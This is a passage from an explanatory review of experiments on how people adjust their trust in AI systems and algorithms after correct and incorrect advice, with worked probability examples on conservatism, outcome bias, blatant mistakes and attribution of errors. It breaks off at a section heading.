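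Biswas and colleagues therefore ran the analysis under several rules for which belief changes to include. The strictest rule kept 3,430 changes, less than half of the total, and a lenient one kept 5,670. A third kept 6,560 by assigning a standard prior strength of 5, 10 or 20 to many of the people without usable answers.

### Half the expected movement

For each person and task, the researchers calculated how the person's initial belief would change under the formula. They then fitted a line relating the reported changes to the calculated ones. A slope of 1 means that reported beliefs changed as much as the calculated ones, a slope above 1 means overreaction, and a slope below 1 means conservatism.

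The slope was 0.52 under the strict rule, with a standard error of 0.06, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under the other rules. People changed their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own answers to the hypothetical questions implied they should.

The slope of 0.52 mainly measures how far apart users' reactions to successes and failures were, because the researchers subtracted each person's average change within a task before fitting the line. It doesn't quite show that users underreacted by half to each failure. Take a user at 80% with a prior strength of 10, who should rise by 1.8 points after a success and fall by 7.3 after a failure, a difference of 9.1. A slope of 0.52 makes the difference about 4.7. The user might rise by 0.9 and fall by 3.8, or not rise at all and fall by 4.7. Both are underreactions to failure. But a user at 30% should fall by only 2.7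 points after a failure, so falling by 4.7 and not rising after successes would be an overreaction to failure with the same slope.

### Reports that did not move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (August 2026) reanalyzed the same data to see how often people changed their reports at all. In 67.3% of rounds, the participant gave exactly the same number before and after the outcome. In another 9%, the number changed by less than five points. Beliefs that followed the benchmark would have stayed the same in only about 5% of rounds.

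The slope therefore depends heavily on which reports go into it:

| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All that have a benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Leaving out tasks where "no change" described the person's reports best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only tasks where the person's report changed at least twice | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

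Biswas and colleagues selected the reports in the last row because they had changed, so they warn against concluding from that row that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly.

Suppose the benchmark calls for a fall of 5 points, and every user's belief falls by 2.5, but users report only multiples of 5. About half of them will be close enough to the next lower multiple to report a fall of 5 points, and the rest will report no change. The average report falls by 2.5 points, half of the benchmark. Among users whose reports changed, the average fall is 5 points, which matches the benchmark even though every one of them underreacted by half. The reports would look the same if half the users had lowered their belief by the full 5 points and the rest had not changed theirs at all.

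When users changed their reports, they changed them a lot. The average change was 4 points across all reports, including those that did not change, and about 12 points among those that did. Among the reports that changed, a success and a failure seen from the same starting belief led to answers about 19 points apart. The benchmark would produce a difference that large if the person's prior strength and the number of outcomes so far added up to about 5.

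### When reports moved, and for whom

How surprising the outcome was best predicted whether users changed their ratings. Biswas and colleagues measured surprise as the distance between a user's earlier belief and the outcome, scored as 0 for a failure or 100 for a success. For a user with a belief of 90%, a failure is 90 points away and a success is 10. The odds of a change were almost four times as high at the greatest possible distance as at no distance.

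With surprise held constant, participants were somewhat more likely to change their reports after the assistant's errors than after its correct answers. They were also more likely to do so when their own answer had been right, and less likely when they already thought highly of the assistant. They changed about 37% of their reports in each of the first three rounds of a task and roughly 30% after that, and some decline is consistent with the benchmark.

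Personal characteristics explained much less. Knowledge of AI, confidence, general trust in automation, enjoyment of hard thinking and accuracy at the task all failed to predict whether a flat line would best fit a person's reports on a task. People were fairly consistent across tasks, though. If a flat line fitted best on two of a person's tasks, it also fitted best on the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% if the other two both showed some change.

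Some participants never changed their answer within a task in all 30 rounds. Their beliefs were initially off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, slightly less than everyone else's 30.5. By the end of a task, everyone else's error had shrunk to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5. The outcomes they saw were just as surprising on average, so the lack of change wasn't because their beliefs were already accurate. Their estimated prior strengths were somewhat higher, partly because more of them had been given the standard value of 10. But even with a prior strength of 10, ten outcomes should have moved their beliefs halfway to the observed success rate and cut the error to about 15 points.

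Among the people who did change their ratings, error shrank by a little under a third, which is what the benchmark gives for a prior strength of about 22. That prior would be too strong for someone with no experience of such systems, but it might be about right for someone who has used chatbots every day for two years, if that experience is relevant to the task. The view that users change their ratings too little therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers estimated prior strength correctly.

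### What the slider may hide

A user's belief can change even when their reported rating stays at 80. Of the 2,352 reports that changed, only 87 changed by less than two points, although a user at 90% with a prior strength of 10 should gain less than a point from each success. Participants evidently thought in round numbers or didn't bother to record small changes. They also had to give four ratings after each round, or 120 in total, which gave them a reason to leave some unchanged.

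Rounding on its own shouldn't lower the slope much, because people who round will sometimes report too large a change and sometimes none, and these errors tend to cancel. Waiting to report a change is a bigger problem. Suppose a user doesn't change their answer until their belief has moved a long way. Four successes may raise the belief by a few points, and a failure may then bring it back down before the user has reported any of it. The user's belief has followed the benchmark throughout, but their answer hasn't changed. Biswas and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish this from a belief that didn't change.

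The evidence from people who never changed their ratings has the same weakness. Their final ratings were less accurate than other people's, but some of them may have learned more than they reported.

### Whether people can predict their own reactions

The estimate of prior strength assumes that people know how they would react to an outcome they haven't seen yet. If they exaggerate their reactions, the benchmark will be too high. Someone who predicts a rating of 85% after a success and 65% after a failure appears to have a prior strength of 4. If it is really 9, the two ratings should differ by 10 points in the first round, but the benchmark difference is 20. Even if this person updated perfectly, their slope in that round would be 0.5.

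Exaggeration seems quite likely because asking two questions in a row that differ only in whether the answer was correct encourages people to give different numbers. Careless answers would also lower the slope, even if people didn't exaggerate on average, because random error in the calculated changes makes the reported changes look less closely related to them. The people who claim they would react most strongly have the largest calculated changes, so they influence the fitted line most.

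The alternative rules don't deal with this. They change which answers count as usable or fill in missing values, but otherwise the answers are accepted as given.

A better check would be to see how the slope changes over the ten rounds. For the person with a true prior strength of 9 and an apparent one of 4, the slope would rise from 0.5 in the first round to 0.74 by the tenth, because each outcome adds one to both totals and makes the original mistake less important. If a user simply gave every outcome half its proper weight, the slope would not climb steadily towards 1.

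A defender of the conservative reading can correctly reply that these people fell short of a standard they had set themselves, but the mistake could be in either their prediction or their reaction.

Ten rounds are also too few to tell how each person learns. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 models of how reports might develop. When they simulated ten-round sequences from a model in which reports never change, their method picked the correct model 60% of the time. The rate was 40% for a model that weights good and bad news differently, and between 4% and 16% for several others. In the real data, the no-change model fit best in 35.5% of cases and the good-and-bad-news model in 26.1%. These labels are unreliable for any particular person, but the average slope doesn't depend on them.

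### Errors that users cannot see

Participants in this experiment always learned the correct answer. Many users of AI systems don't, and their opinions may hardly change because they don't know whether the system was right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that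 had always been right.

The second result looks like extreme conservatism, but the benchmark may not have required any change. When the researchers tried out the questions on 90 students without a chatbot, the students got 47% right, about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is guessing between two options will agree with an adviser half of the time, whether the adviser is always right or always wrong. Disagreement therefore reveals nothing about the adviser, and the proportionate update is zero. (The conversations may have given something away, since the chatbot sometimes struggled to argue coherently for a wrong answer.)

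The people who did get feedback weren't especially slow to react. Someone who starts at 80% and sees four failures in a row should still think the chatbot is right more often than not, unless their prior strength is below 7. Most people had stopped following it by then. This measures reliance, not belief, and people may have suspected the chatbot of trying to mislead them because it was wrong every time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users generally need a lot of evidence before they respond.

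A German experiment shows how easily users can seem to change their ratings too slowly. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. Participants did this first alone, then on a later day with advice from a simulated AI. The session with advice had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every second block and once more at the end.

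The published accounts disagree about whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. The article's abstract and a poster abstract by Peters, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, say that it rose. The article's results, discussion and conclusion all say that it fell, as does Peters in a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*. The sign of the main coefficient in the regression table fits a rise, so the table doesn't resolve the disagreement. A fall is the more likely reading, since the detailed discussion describes one throughout.

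On that reading, trust didn't clearly change when accuracy dropped to 75%, and fell only after the blocks at 60% and 45%. The slow start may not be conservatism, because participants had little to notice at first. Working alone, they performed about as well as someone who gets 68% of the images right. Such a person would agree with the advice 64% of the time when it was 90% accurate and 59% of the time when it was 75% accurate, which is about one extra disagreement in a block of 24.

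Even a user who spotted every error should have changed their estimate of the AI's reliability only slightly at first. Suppose they started at 90%, with a prior strength of 10, and treated that reliability as fixed. Their estimate should have been about 87% at the second rating, after the block at 75%, and 76% at the third, after the two worst blocks. It should have recovered only to 80% by the end. Trust in the experiment didn't return to its original level either. Peters takes this as a sign that trust is easy to lose and hard to gain, but a user who only counted the AI's right and wrong answers would also have finished ten points below where they started.

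## The view that users judge the result instead of the system

Users may judge a system by how the task ended. Those who think users overreact and those who think users are too conservative both assume instead that users respond to whether the system was right. If users judge by how the task ended, a doctor who learns of Brian's cancer will lower their rating of the system more than one who learns of Mark's polyps, although the system made the same mistake about both men. Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for judging the same decision or advice as worse because it happened to end badly. The classic evidence for it comes from judgments of human decisions.

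### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the physician's decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

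The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the average gap was 0.70. The gap might have been larger if each student had seen only one version of each case, because many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias.

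The result from twenty students holds up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. These people mostly thought that the outcome *should* count, though, averaging more than 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). They answered this after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying the rating they had just given. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

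In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring trust, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let someone else decide for them. The students imagined a fellow student choosing twice between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the "mystery deck". In one condition, the fellow student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that fewer than half the cards in the mystery deck are red, and a mistake after a red card. But when the fellow student won both times, and so had been wrong to switch, 13 of 29 students became more willing to hand over later choices and 1 became less willing. When the fellow student lost both times, and so had been right to switch, 3 of 29 became more willing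 and 12 became less willing.

People may infer less from an AI system's results than from a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) told 900 people that identical sequences of outcomes came from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. Outcome bias towards AI systems could therefore be weaker than these experiments suggest, and it needs to be tested separately.

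### Wrong advice that did no harm

Yang and colleagues looked for outcome bias in their picture-recognition experiment, in which an algorithm suggested which of two pictures people had seen before. Participants knew that the algorithm was imperfect but not how often it erred. In each trial, the participant's first answer, the algorithm's advice and the participant's final answer could each be right or wrong, giving eight patterns. The table gives the average trust adjustment for each pattern, in points on the 100-point slider. The researchers combined the groups whose algorithm was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, because the algorithm's reliability had no significant effect on the adjustments.

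| User's first answer | Algorithm's advice | User's final answer | Participants who had such trials | Average trust adjustment (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | not analysed |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |
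| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | not analysed |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |

When participants started with the right answer and the algorithm gave wrong advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they took the advice and ended up wrong, but only 3.7 if they kept their own answer and ended up right, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). After correct advice, the final result made no significant difference. Participants who had started wrong gained 1.9 points if they switched to the right answer and 1.6 if they did not (*p* = 0.29). Yang and colleagues suggest that a self-serving bias hid the effect of the final result in this second case. People like to take credit for good results, so participants may have given the algorithm too little credit for correcting them.

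Trust depended far more on whether the advice was right than on how the trial ended. When the participant was right from start to finish, trust rose by 1.2 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 after wrong advice, a gap of 4.9. When the participant was wrong from start to finish, the gap was 5.8. These gaps are about four times as large as the 1.3 points that Yang and colleagues attribute to outcome bias. So participants mostly judged the system, and the result shifted their judgment a little.

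Even the 1.3 points may not all be bias, because participants' own choices determined the final result. They ended up wrong in these trials by following the algorithm, and people presumably follow it more when they trust it more. Someone who starts with a higher belief is justified in lowering it more. With the same prior strength, a user at 85% should lose 1.35 times as much as a user at 63%, which is also the ratio of 5.0 to 3.7.

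But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because participants who followed correct advice gained slightly more than those who ignored it. If the explanation were complete, they should have gained less than half as much at the same two beliefs, since they had less room to be impressed.

Inattention could explain both comparisons. The feedback covered only participants' own final answers, so those who had followed the algorithm could tell at once whether it had been right, while those who had gone against it had to recall what it had suggested. If some didn't bother, average trust would change less when people had ignored the advice, whether the advice was good or bad. The table shows this pattern, although the difference after good advice could easily be due to chance.

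### Extra credit for being right when the user was wrong

Correct advice raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the algorithm corrected a mistake and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right answer (*p* < 0.001 for the difference). Yang and colleagues call this a *contrast effect*, meaning that people's judgment of something depends on what they compare it to, as when an average job candidate looks better after two weak ones.

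They illustrate the contrast effect with another pair of invented patients, Amy and Marina, who both have skin cancer. A clinical system detects both cancers, but a human doctor detects only Amy's. Under the contrast effect, the system should gain more trust from Marina's case, even though it was right about both women. Wrong advice should likewise lower trust more when the user's own answer was right. Trust did fall by 5.0 points when participants' initial answers were right and by 4.2 when they were wrong, but that difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

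There is a reasonable case for the contrast effect, although Yang and colleagues count it as irrational. The plain count treats every case as equally difficult, but a user who got a picture wrong has some reason to think it was a hard one. Suppose a good algorithm gets 80% of hard pictures and 99% of easy ones right, while a poor algorithm gets 50% and 90%. The good algorithm is 1.6 times as likely as the poor one to get a hard picture right, but only 1.1 times as likely to get an easy one right. The poor algorithm is 10 times as likely as the good one to get an easy picture wrong, but only 2.5 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. A user who reasoned from these differences would show both halves of the contrast effect.

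Usefulness matters as well. A system that is right only when the user is already right doesn't improve the user's performance. If trust is a willingness to depend on the system, users can reasonably trust it more for catching their mistakes, even if they don't think it is any more reliable.

### Users who caused their own bad results

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) takes its evidence from two earlier experiments with a simulated robot. Participants had to clear a series of possibly dangerous locations quickly and without dying. The robot entered each location first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked, and entering a dangerous location without it was always fatal. The robot's sensor readings followed a script, so participants who worked with the same version got the same recommendations. Differences in their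 results therefore came from their own decisions to follow or ignore the robot.

Participants later rated the robot from 1 to 7 on ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities on which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory bases trust. The researchers then tested whether the share of correct choices predicted the ratings, controlling for the version of the robot and how often the participant had followed it.

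| | First experiment (24 locations) | Second experiment (45 locations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | No clear link (only 78 people answered fully) | Higher with more correct choices, but weakly |
| Benevolence | Higher, by 0.13 points per extra correct choice | Higher, by 0.10 points per extra correct choice |
| Integrity | Higher with more correct choices | No clear link |

Users who did badly were therefore more likely to doubt that the robot cared about them than that it was competent. The evidence is weakest for ability, which is the closest of the three to perceived dependability. In the second experiment, adding people's choices to the model improved its predictions of the ability rating only marginally (*p* = 0.08).

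Gurney and colleagues suspect that people's mood after the mission affected their ratings, but they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from the data. The ratings may instead reflect how useful the robot was to each person. If two people followed the robot equally often and one made more correct choices, that person must have been better at telling its good advice from its bad. Several versions of the robot explained what its sensors had picked up, which might have helped attentive participants spot its errors. A robot whose errors a person can spot is a better partner for that person. Participants also gave their ratings after a whole mission of 8 or 45 locations, so the ratings cannot show the effect of one bad result.

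### Slow days and unwanted topics

Field studies also link good results to trust among people with something real at stake. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a tool to 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. It recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers used it for up to seven days, and after each day they rated their trust in it and said how their earnings compared with its estimate.

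In the researchers' fitted model, trust at the start was 3.70 out of 5 when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the estimate, and 3.16 when they felt they had earned less. The gap then shrank by about 0.12 points a day, which would close it within about five days. Some of this narrowing could be because disappointed drivers left, since only 33 of the 51 drivers finished all seven days.

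The drivers' reaction was more reasonable than outcome bias would imply. The tool estimated earnings, so a disappointing day was evidence, though weak, that the estimate was too high. The estimates were averages of what drivers had earned in the same city at the same hour of the week, and even a perfect average is higher than actual earnings on many days. Overall, drivers said they earned less than the estimate on 28% of days, more on 23% and about the same on 49%, which suggests that the estimates were not far off.

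Earnings well above the estimate are also a sign of inaccuracy. A driver who cared only about accuracy would trust the tool less after an unexpectedly good day, while one who judged it by the result would trust it more. Chen and colleagues combined the good days with the accurate ones in this comparison, so either kind of driver could have produced the gap between 3.70 and 3.16.

Students judged a system for assigning course topics in much the same way. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues ran an experiment in 39 German university courses, where 329 students listed the topics they wanted to work on and then learned which one they got. Some lecturers said they would assign the topics themselves, and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. Others said an AI would do it. In fact, the same simple matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course.

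Students who considered their topic more favourable reported much more trust in whoever they thought had made the decision. The data were more than a billion billion times more likely if trust was related to favourability than if it wasn't. Trust did not appear to depend on whether students thought a lecturer or an AI had decided, and the data were nearly four times more likely if this had no effect on trust than if it had one.

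A matching system is supposed to give students topics they want, so a student's own topic is some evidence of how well it works. But if five students want the same topic, four will be disappointed however good the system is. The study also can't establish the direction of influence. Esch and colleagues didn't randomly assign who got a good topic, and they measured favourability by asking students how favourable the result was for them personally. Students who trusted the process may have been happier with what it gave them.

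None of these four studies of AI systems and other algorithms assigned the final result at random. Random assignment made Baron and Hershey's case against their students strong. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which chance decided how risky investments turned out, yet people's trust in the financial agents still depended on the results. A similar experiment with an AI adviser would keep the advice and the user's response the same and let chance decide how the task ended.

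### What a result reveals

Baron and Hershey thought that judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. Bad decisions are more likely to end badly, so observers who don't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something from the result. Judging by the result is a bias when observers already have all the relevant information, as the students did when they read that 8% of patients die from the operation.

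The most relevant information for a user of an AI system is whether its advice was right. Participants in the picture experiment could always work that out, so no belief about the system's reliability can justify any part of the extra 1.3-point fall that the final result caused.

Users often can't tell how reliable a system is. In chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers still found a consistently wrong chatbot less persuasive and more deceptive than a helpful one. But participants' estimates of how often a chatbot erred reflected its actual record only if they got feedback. Someone who can't check the advice but can see how the task ended should give the result some weight.

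How much use depends on how closely results follow the quality of the advice. Suppose that 80% of a system's recommendations are sound. Sound advice ends well 80% of the time, and unsound advice ends well 50% of the time. In 100 cases, we would expect:

| | Ends well | Ends badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Unsound advice | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

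A good result raises the chance that the advice was sound from 80% to 86% (64 in 74). A bad result lowers it to 62% (16 in 26), so the advice was still more likely sound than not.

The user's belief about the system's overall reliability should move much less. Suppose a user starts at 80%, with a prior strength of 10 cases. If they knew the latest advice was unsound, their belief would fall to 72.7%. If they know only that the task ended badly, they should count the case as 0.62 of a success, because that is the chance that the advice was sound. Their belief then falls to 8.62 in 11, or 78.3%. A good result should raise it from 80% by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if they knew the advice was sound.

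A user who treats every bad result as an error by the system will therefore react about four times too strongly to each one. This would look like the overreaction that others blame on impatience with machines, although the user might judge a human adviser the same way. The user would also give the system too much credit for good results, but the mistakes don't cancel out. Someone who counted results as right and wrong answers would eventually conclude that the system is right 74% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

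A bad result is stronger evidence of unsound advice when sound advice rarely ends badly. In the example above, a bad result is 2.5 times as likely after unsound advice as after sound advice. Now suppose that a "very low risk" verdict from the cancer system is sound 80% of the time. Suppose also that one in 200 patients has cancer when the verdict is sound, and one in 10 when it isn't. Cancer is then 20 times as likely after an unsound verdict. When Brian's doctor learns of the diagnosis, the chance that the verdict was sound should drop from 80% to 17%. For a doctor with a prior strength of 10, belief in the system's overall reliability should fall to 74.2%, nearly as far as if an expert had confirmed the mistake. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the chance that the verdict was sound should rise only to 82%.

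## The view that a large change can be reasonable

If a calculator gave 7 as the answer to 2 + 2, most people would stop using it without waiting to count more right and wrong answers. They know that calculators either work or are broken, so one wrong sum is enough to show that theirs is broken. If users think about AI systems in the same way, some large falls in trust that look like overreaction may be sound inferences.

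### Two kinds of system

Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is sound and right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only 50% of the time. Its expected reliability is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%.

Then the system gets a case wrong. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 900 would be sound, and 45 of those would fail on any given case. The other 100 would be faulty, and 50 of those would fail, so more than half of the 95 failures come from faulty systems. The chance that this system is faulty rises from 10% to 53%, and its expected reliability falls to 71.3%. A success would have raised its expected reliability only to 92.5%.

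These figures depend heavily on how much the user suspected a fault beforehand:

| Initial chance that the system is faulty | Expected reliability | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 86.7% | 58.5% |

The view that a large change can be reasonable is hard to refute, because almost any fall in trust looks reasonable if the user already had suspicions that would justify it. Researchers therefore need to ask users about their suspicions before the failure, rather than infer them afterward from the fall.

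Suspecting a fault can justify a very large fall in belief, but it can't justify giving failures extra weight compared with successes. In the middle row, the fall is 9.5 times the rise, which is exactly the ratio that the plain count gives for a belief of 90.5%. The ratios match because rises and falls must balance on average in both calculations. If a user could expect their belief to be lower on average after the next case, they should lower it now.

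A user who thinks in terms of two kinds of system should also regain trust quickly. After the failure in the middle row, four straight successes would bring expected reliability to 91.5%, slightly above where it started, while recovery would take ten under the plain count. The students in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain trust, so this kind of suspicion doesn't explain why their trust stayed low for so long.

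After a long run of successes, one failure should also do little to lower trust in a system that might have been faulty from the start. If the user in the middle row had seen ten successes before the first failure, that failure should have caused a drop of less than a tenth of a point. Yet operators of the simulated pasteurising plant lost a lot of trust in a pump that had worked for 25 trials, perhaps because they suspected that it had just broken. An operator might think there is a 4% chance that the pump has just broken, that a working pump delivers the right amount 99% of the time, and that a broken one does so half the time. One fault should then lower the pump's expected reliability from 97% to 66%. The plain count gave a fall of only 3.4 points for the same record.

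Software can break in this way too, for instance after a bad update. But a user who knows that the system hasn't changed can't use this argument to explain a large fall in their trust after a long good record.

### Errors that anyone could have avoided

The kind of error can matter as much as whether there was one. In the example used to illustrate the contrast effect, a good algorithm gets 99% of easy pictures and 80% of hard ones right, while a poor one gets 90% and 50% right. A user who is 90% sure of having the good algorithm should be only 47% sure after the algorithm gets an easy picture wrong, but 78% sure after it gets a hard one wrong.

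In two experiments published in 2006, people who searched for targets with the help of an automated aid lost more trust in it when it made errors on trials that looked easy. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. The first experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because in the second, the aid that made easy errors also showed weaknesses in more places.

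A harder trial may just make an error less noticeable, however. If users don't realise that the aid was wrong, they have no reason to lose trust in it. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference paper, define a blatant mistake in just these terms, as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. They ran four experiments:

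- In Experiment 1, people avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but did so less if the researchers had boosted their expertise.
- Experiment 2 used a predictive model in an estimation task. Blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot.
- Experiment 3 was a direct replication of an influential study of algorithm aversion, and suggested that blatant mistakes were part of the reason for the aversion there.
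- Experiment 4 found the same pattern as Experiment 2 with a large language model in a reasoning task.

In Experiments 2 and 4, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made one. This is evidence against the idea that users hold machines to a special standard, which Dietvorst and colleagues inferred because people lost confidence faster in algorithms than in humans. It suggests that people assume any adviser, whether human or algorithm, that gets obvious things wrong probably gets other things wrong too.

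The result about expertise is harder to interpret. Novices may recognise only the algorithm's worst mistakes, while people who know more can also tell when it has got something difficult right. The novices would then be judging it on an unfairly bad sample. If so, their reaction makes sense given what they noticed, but they would trust the algorithm more if they could see its whole record.

### What users expected

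An error should also change a user's trust more when they were confident that the system would get the case right. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) examined expectations in an online experiment on detecting deepfakes (faked images or recordings made with AI). Some participants received an AI system's advice while deciding, and others only after making an initial judgement. The advice improved detection, and its timing did not affect performance. A computational model of the participants' choices indicated that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed over time based on how capable they expected it to be.

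That is how a reasonable user should behave, but expectations would also affect someone who overreacts to every surprise, or who adjusts their trust only half as much as they should. The result does make it unlikely that users reduce their trust by a fixed amount after a failure, regardless of what they expected.

### Blaming the model or the situation

How much a failure should count also depends on its cause. A user who estimates the system's reliability at 80%, with a prior strength of 10, should lower that estimate to 72.7% if the system was at fault, but need not lower it at all if the system failed only because someone forgot to attach a file. If the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the missing file caused the failure, they should lower it to about 77.8%.

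Psychologists have long found that people explain others' behaviour by their character or ability and overlook the circumstances, a tendency called *correspondence bias*. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues planned an experiment to test whether people do the same with an AI coding assistant. American programmers would write Python code for three tasks. After each attempt, they would see code from GitHub Copilot, revise their own, and learn how well both versions performed on hidden tests. Half of the participants would get bad code from Copilot for the second task, and everyone would get good code for the third.

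The bad code contained data column names that didn't exist. Copilot could see the programmer's code but not the data file, so it filled in the names that seemed most likely. The researchers argue that the situation can entirely explain such an error, because the model made the best guess it could with the information it had.

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, AI vendor OwnYourAI's summary of the completed study, reports results for 542 programmers. Bad advice reduced advice-taking by 5.6% on the task where it appeared and by 9.4% on the next task, even though Copilot's code was good again. Participants who knew more about AI were more likely to attribute the error to missing information. One wrote, "I think the AI didn't know the variable names." Those who knew less tended to blame the model, for example its "poor habits in learning", or couldn't explain the error.

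But users who blame the situation for an error may still have reason to trust the system less. Their trust should depend on whether the cause will recur, and a cause outside the model can recur just as reliably as one inside it. If Copilot can't access the data file today, it probably won't have access tomorrow, and it will have to guess the column names again. A programmer who understood the cause could sensibly be more careful with the next task, at least until they had checked those names.

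Leffrang and colleagues found that the participants who understood AI better took less advice overall, especially when it was bad but also when it was good. Knowing why an AI system fails may keep a user from giving up on it after one error, but it also gives them reasons for caution unrelated to that error.

### Easy for a person and easy for an AI

A person who gets easy questions wrong will usually get harder ones wrong too, so school examiners can learn a lot about a pupil from an easy error. The same inference may fail for an AI system. One version of ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam, but ChatGPT also became known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

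Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the habit of carrying this inference over to machines *human projection*. In their model, people judge how hard a task is for an AI by mixing how hard it is for humans with how hard it really is for the AI:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

When *λ* is 0, people judge the AI without reference to what humans find hard, and when *λ* is 1, they assume that the same things are hard for the AI.

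To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, as available in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and its error rate was roughly a fifth whether people found the problems easy or hard.

By contrast, the 911 participants who judged ChatGPT expected it to have about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Participants also estimated its chance of solving a particular hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated again. Based on the researchers' fitted slope, a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. When other participants judged a human test-taker instead, the difference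 was about 11 points. People may therefore have been more cautious about inferring from a failure on an easy problem that an AI was less likely to solve a hard one, though the groups were too small to be sure.

Difficulty mattered more for successes than for failures. Solving one of the hardest problems raised the estimate for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving one of the easiest. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also have directly compared the problem they saw with the one they had to make a prediction about. The second problem was always hard, so a failure on an easy one might have seemed less relevant to it.

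ChatGPT's error rate was flat across difficulty levels, so participants were wrong about where its errors would fall, but they may still have been right to treat easy errors as more revealing. That depends on how better and worse AI systems differ. Suppose one system fails 20% of problems at every level of difficulty, and a worse one fails 40% at every level. Any failure is then twice as likely to come from the worse system, so an easy failure reveals no more than a hard one. But suppose the better system fails 5% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while the worse one fails 20% and 45%. An easy failure is now four times as likely to come from the worse system, and a hard one only 1.5 times. We can't determine which case is closer to the truth from a single system's record, and ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date.

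### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

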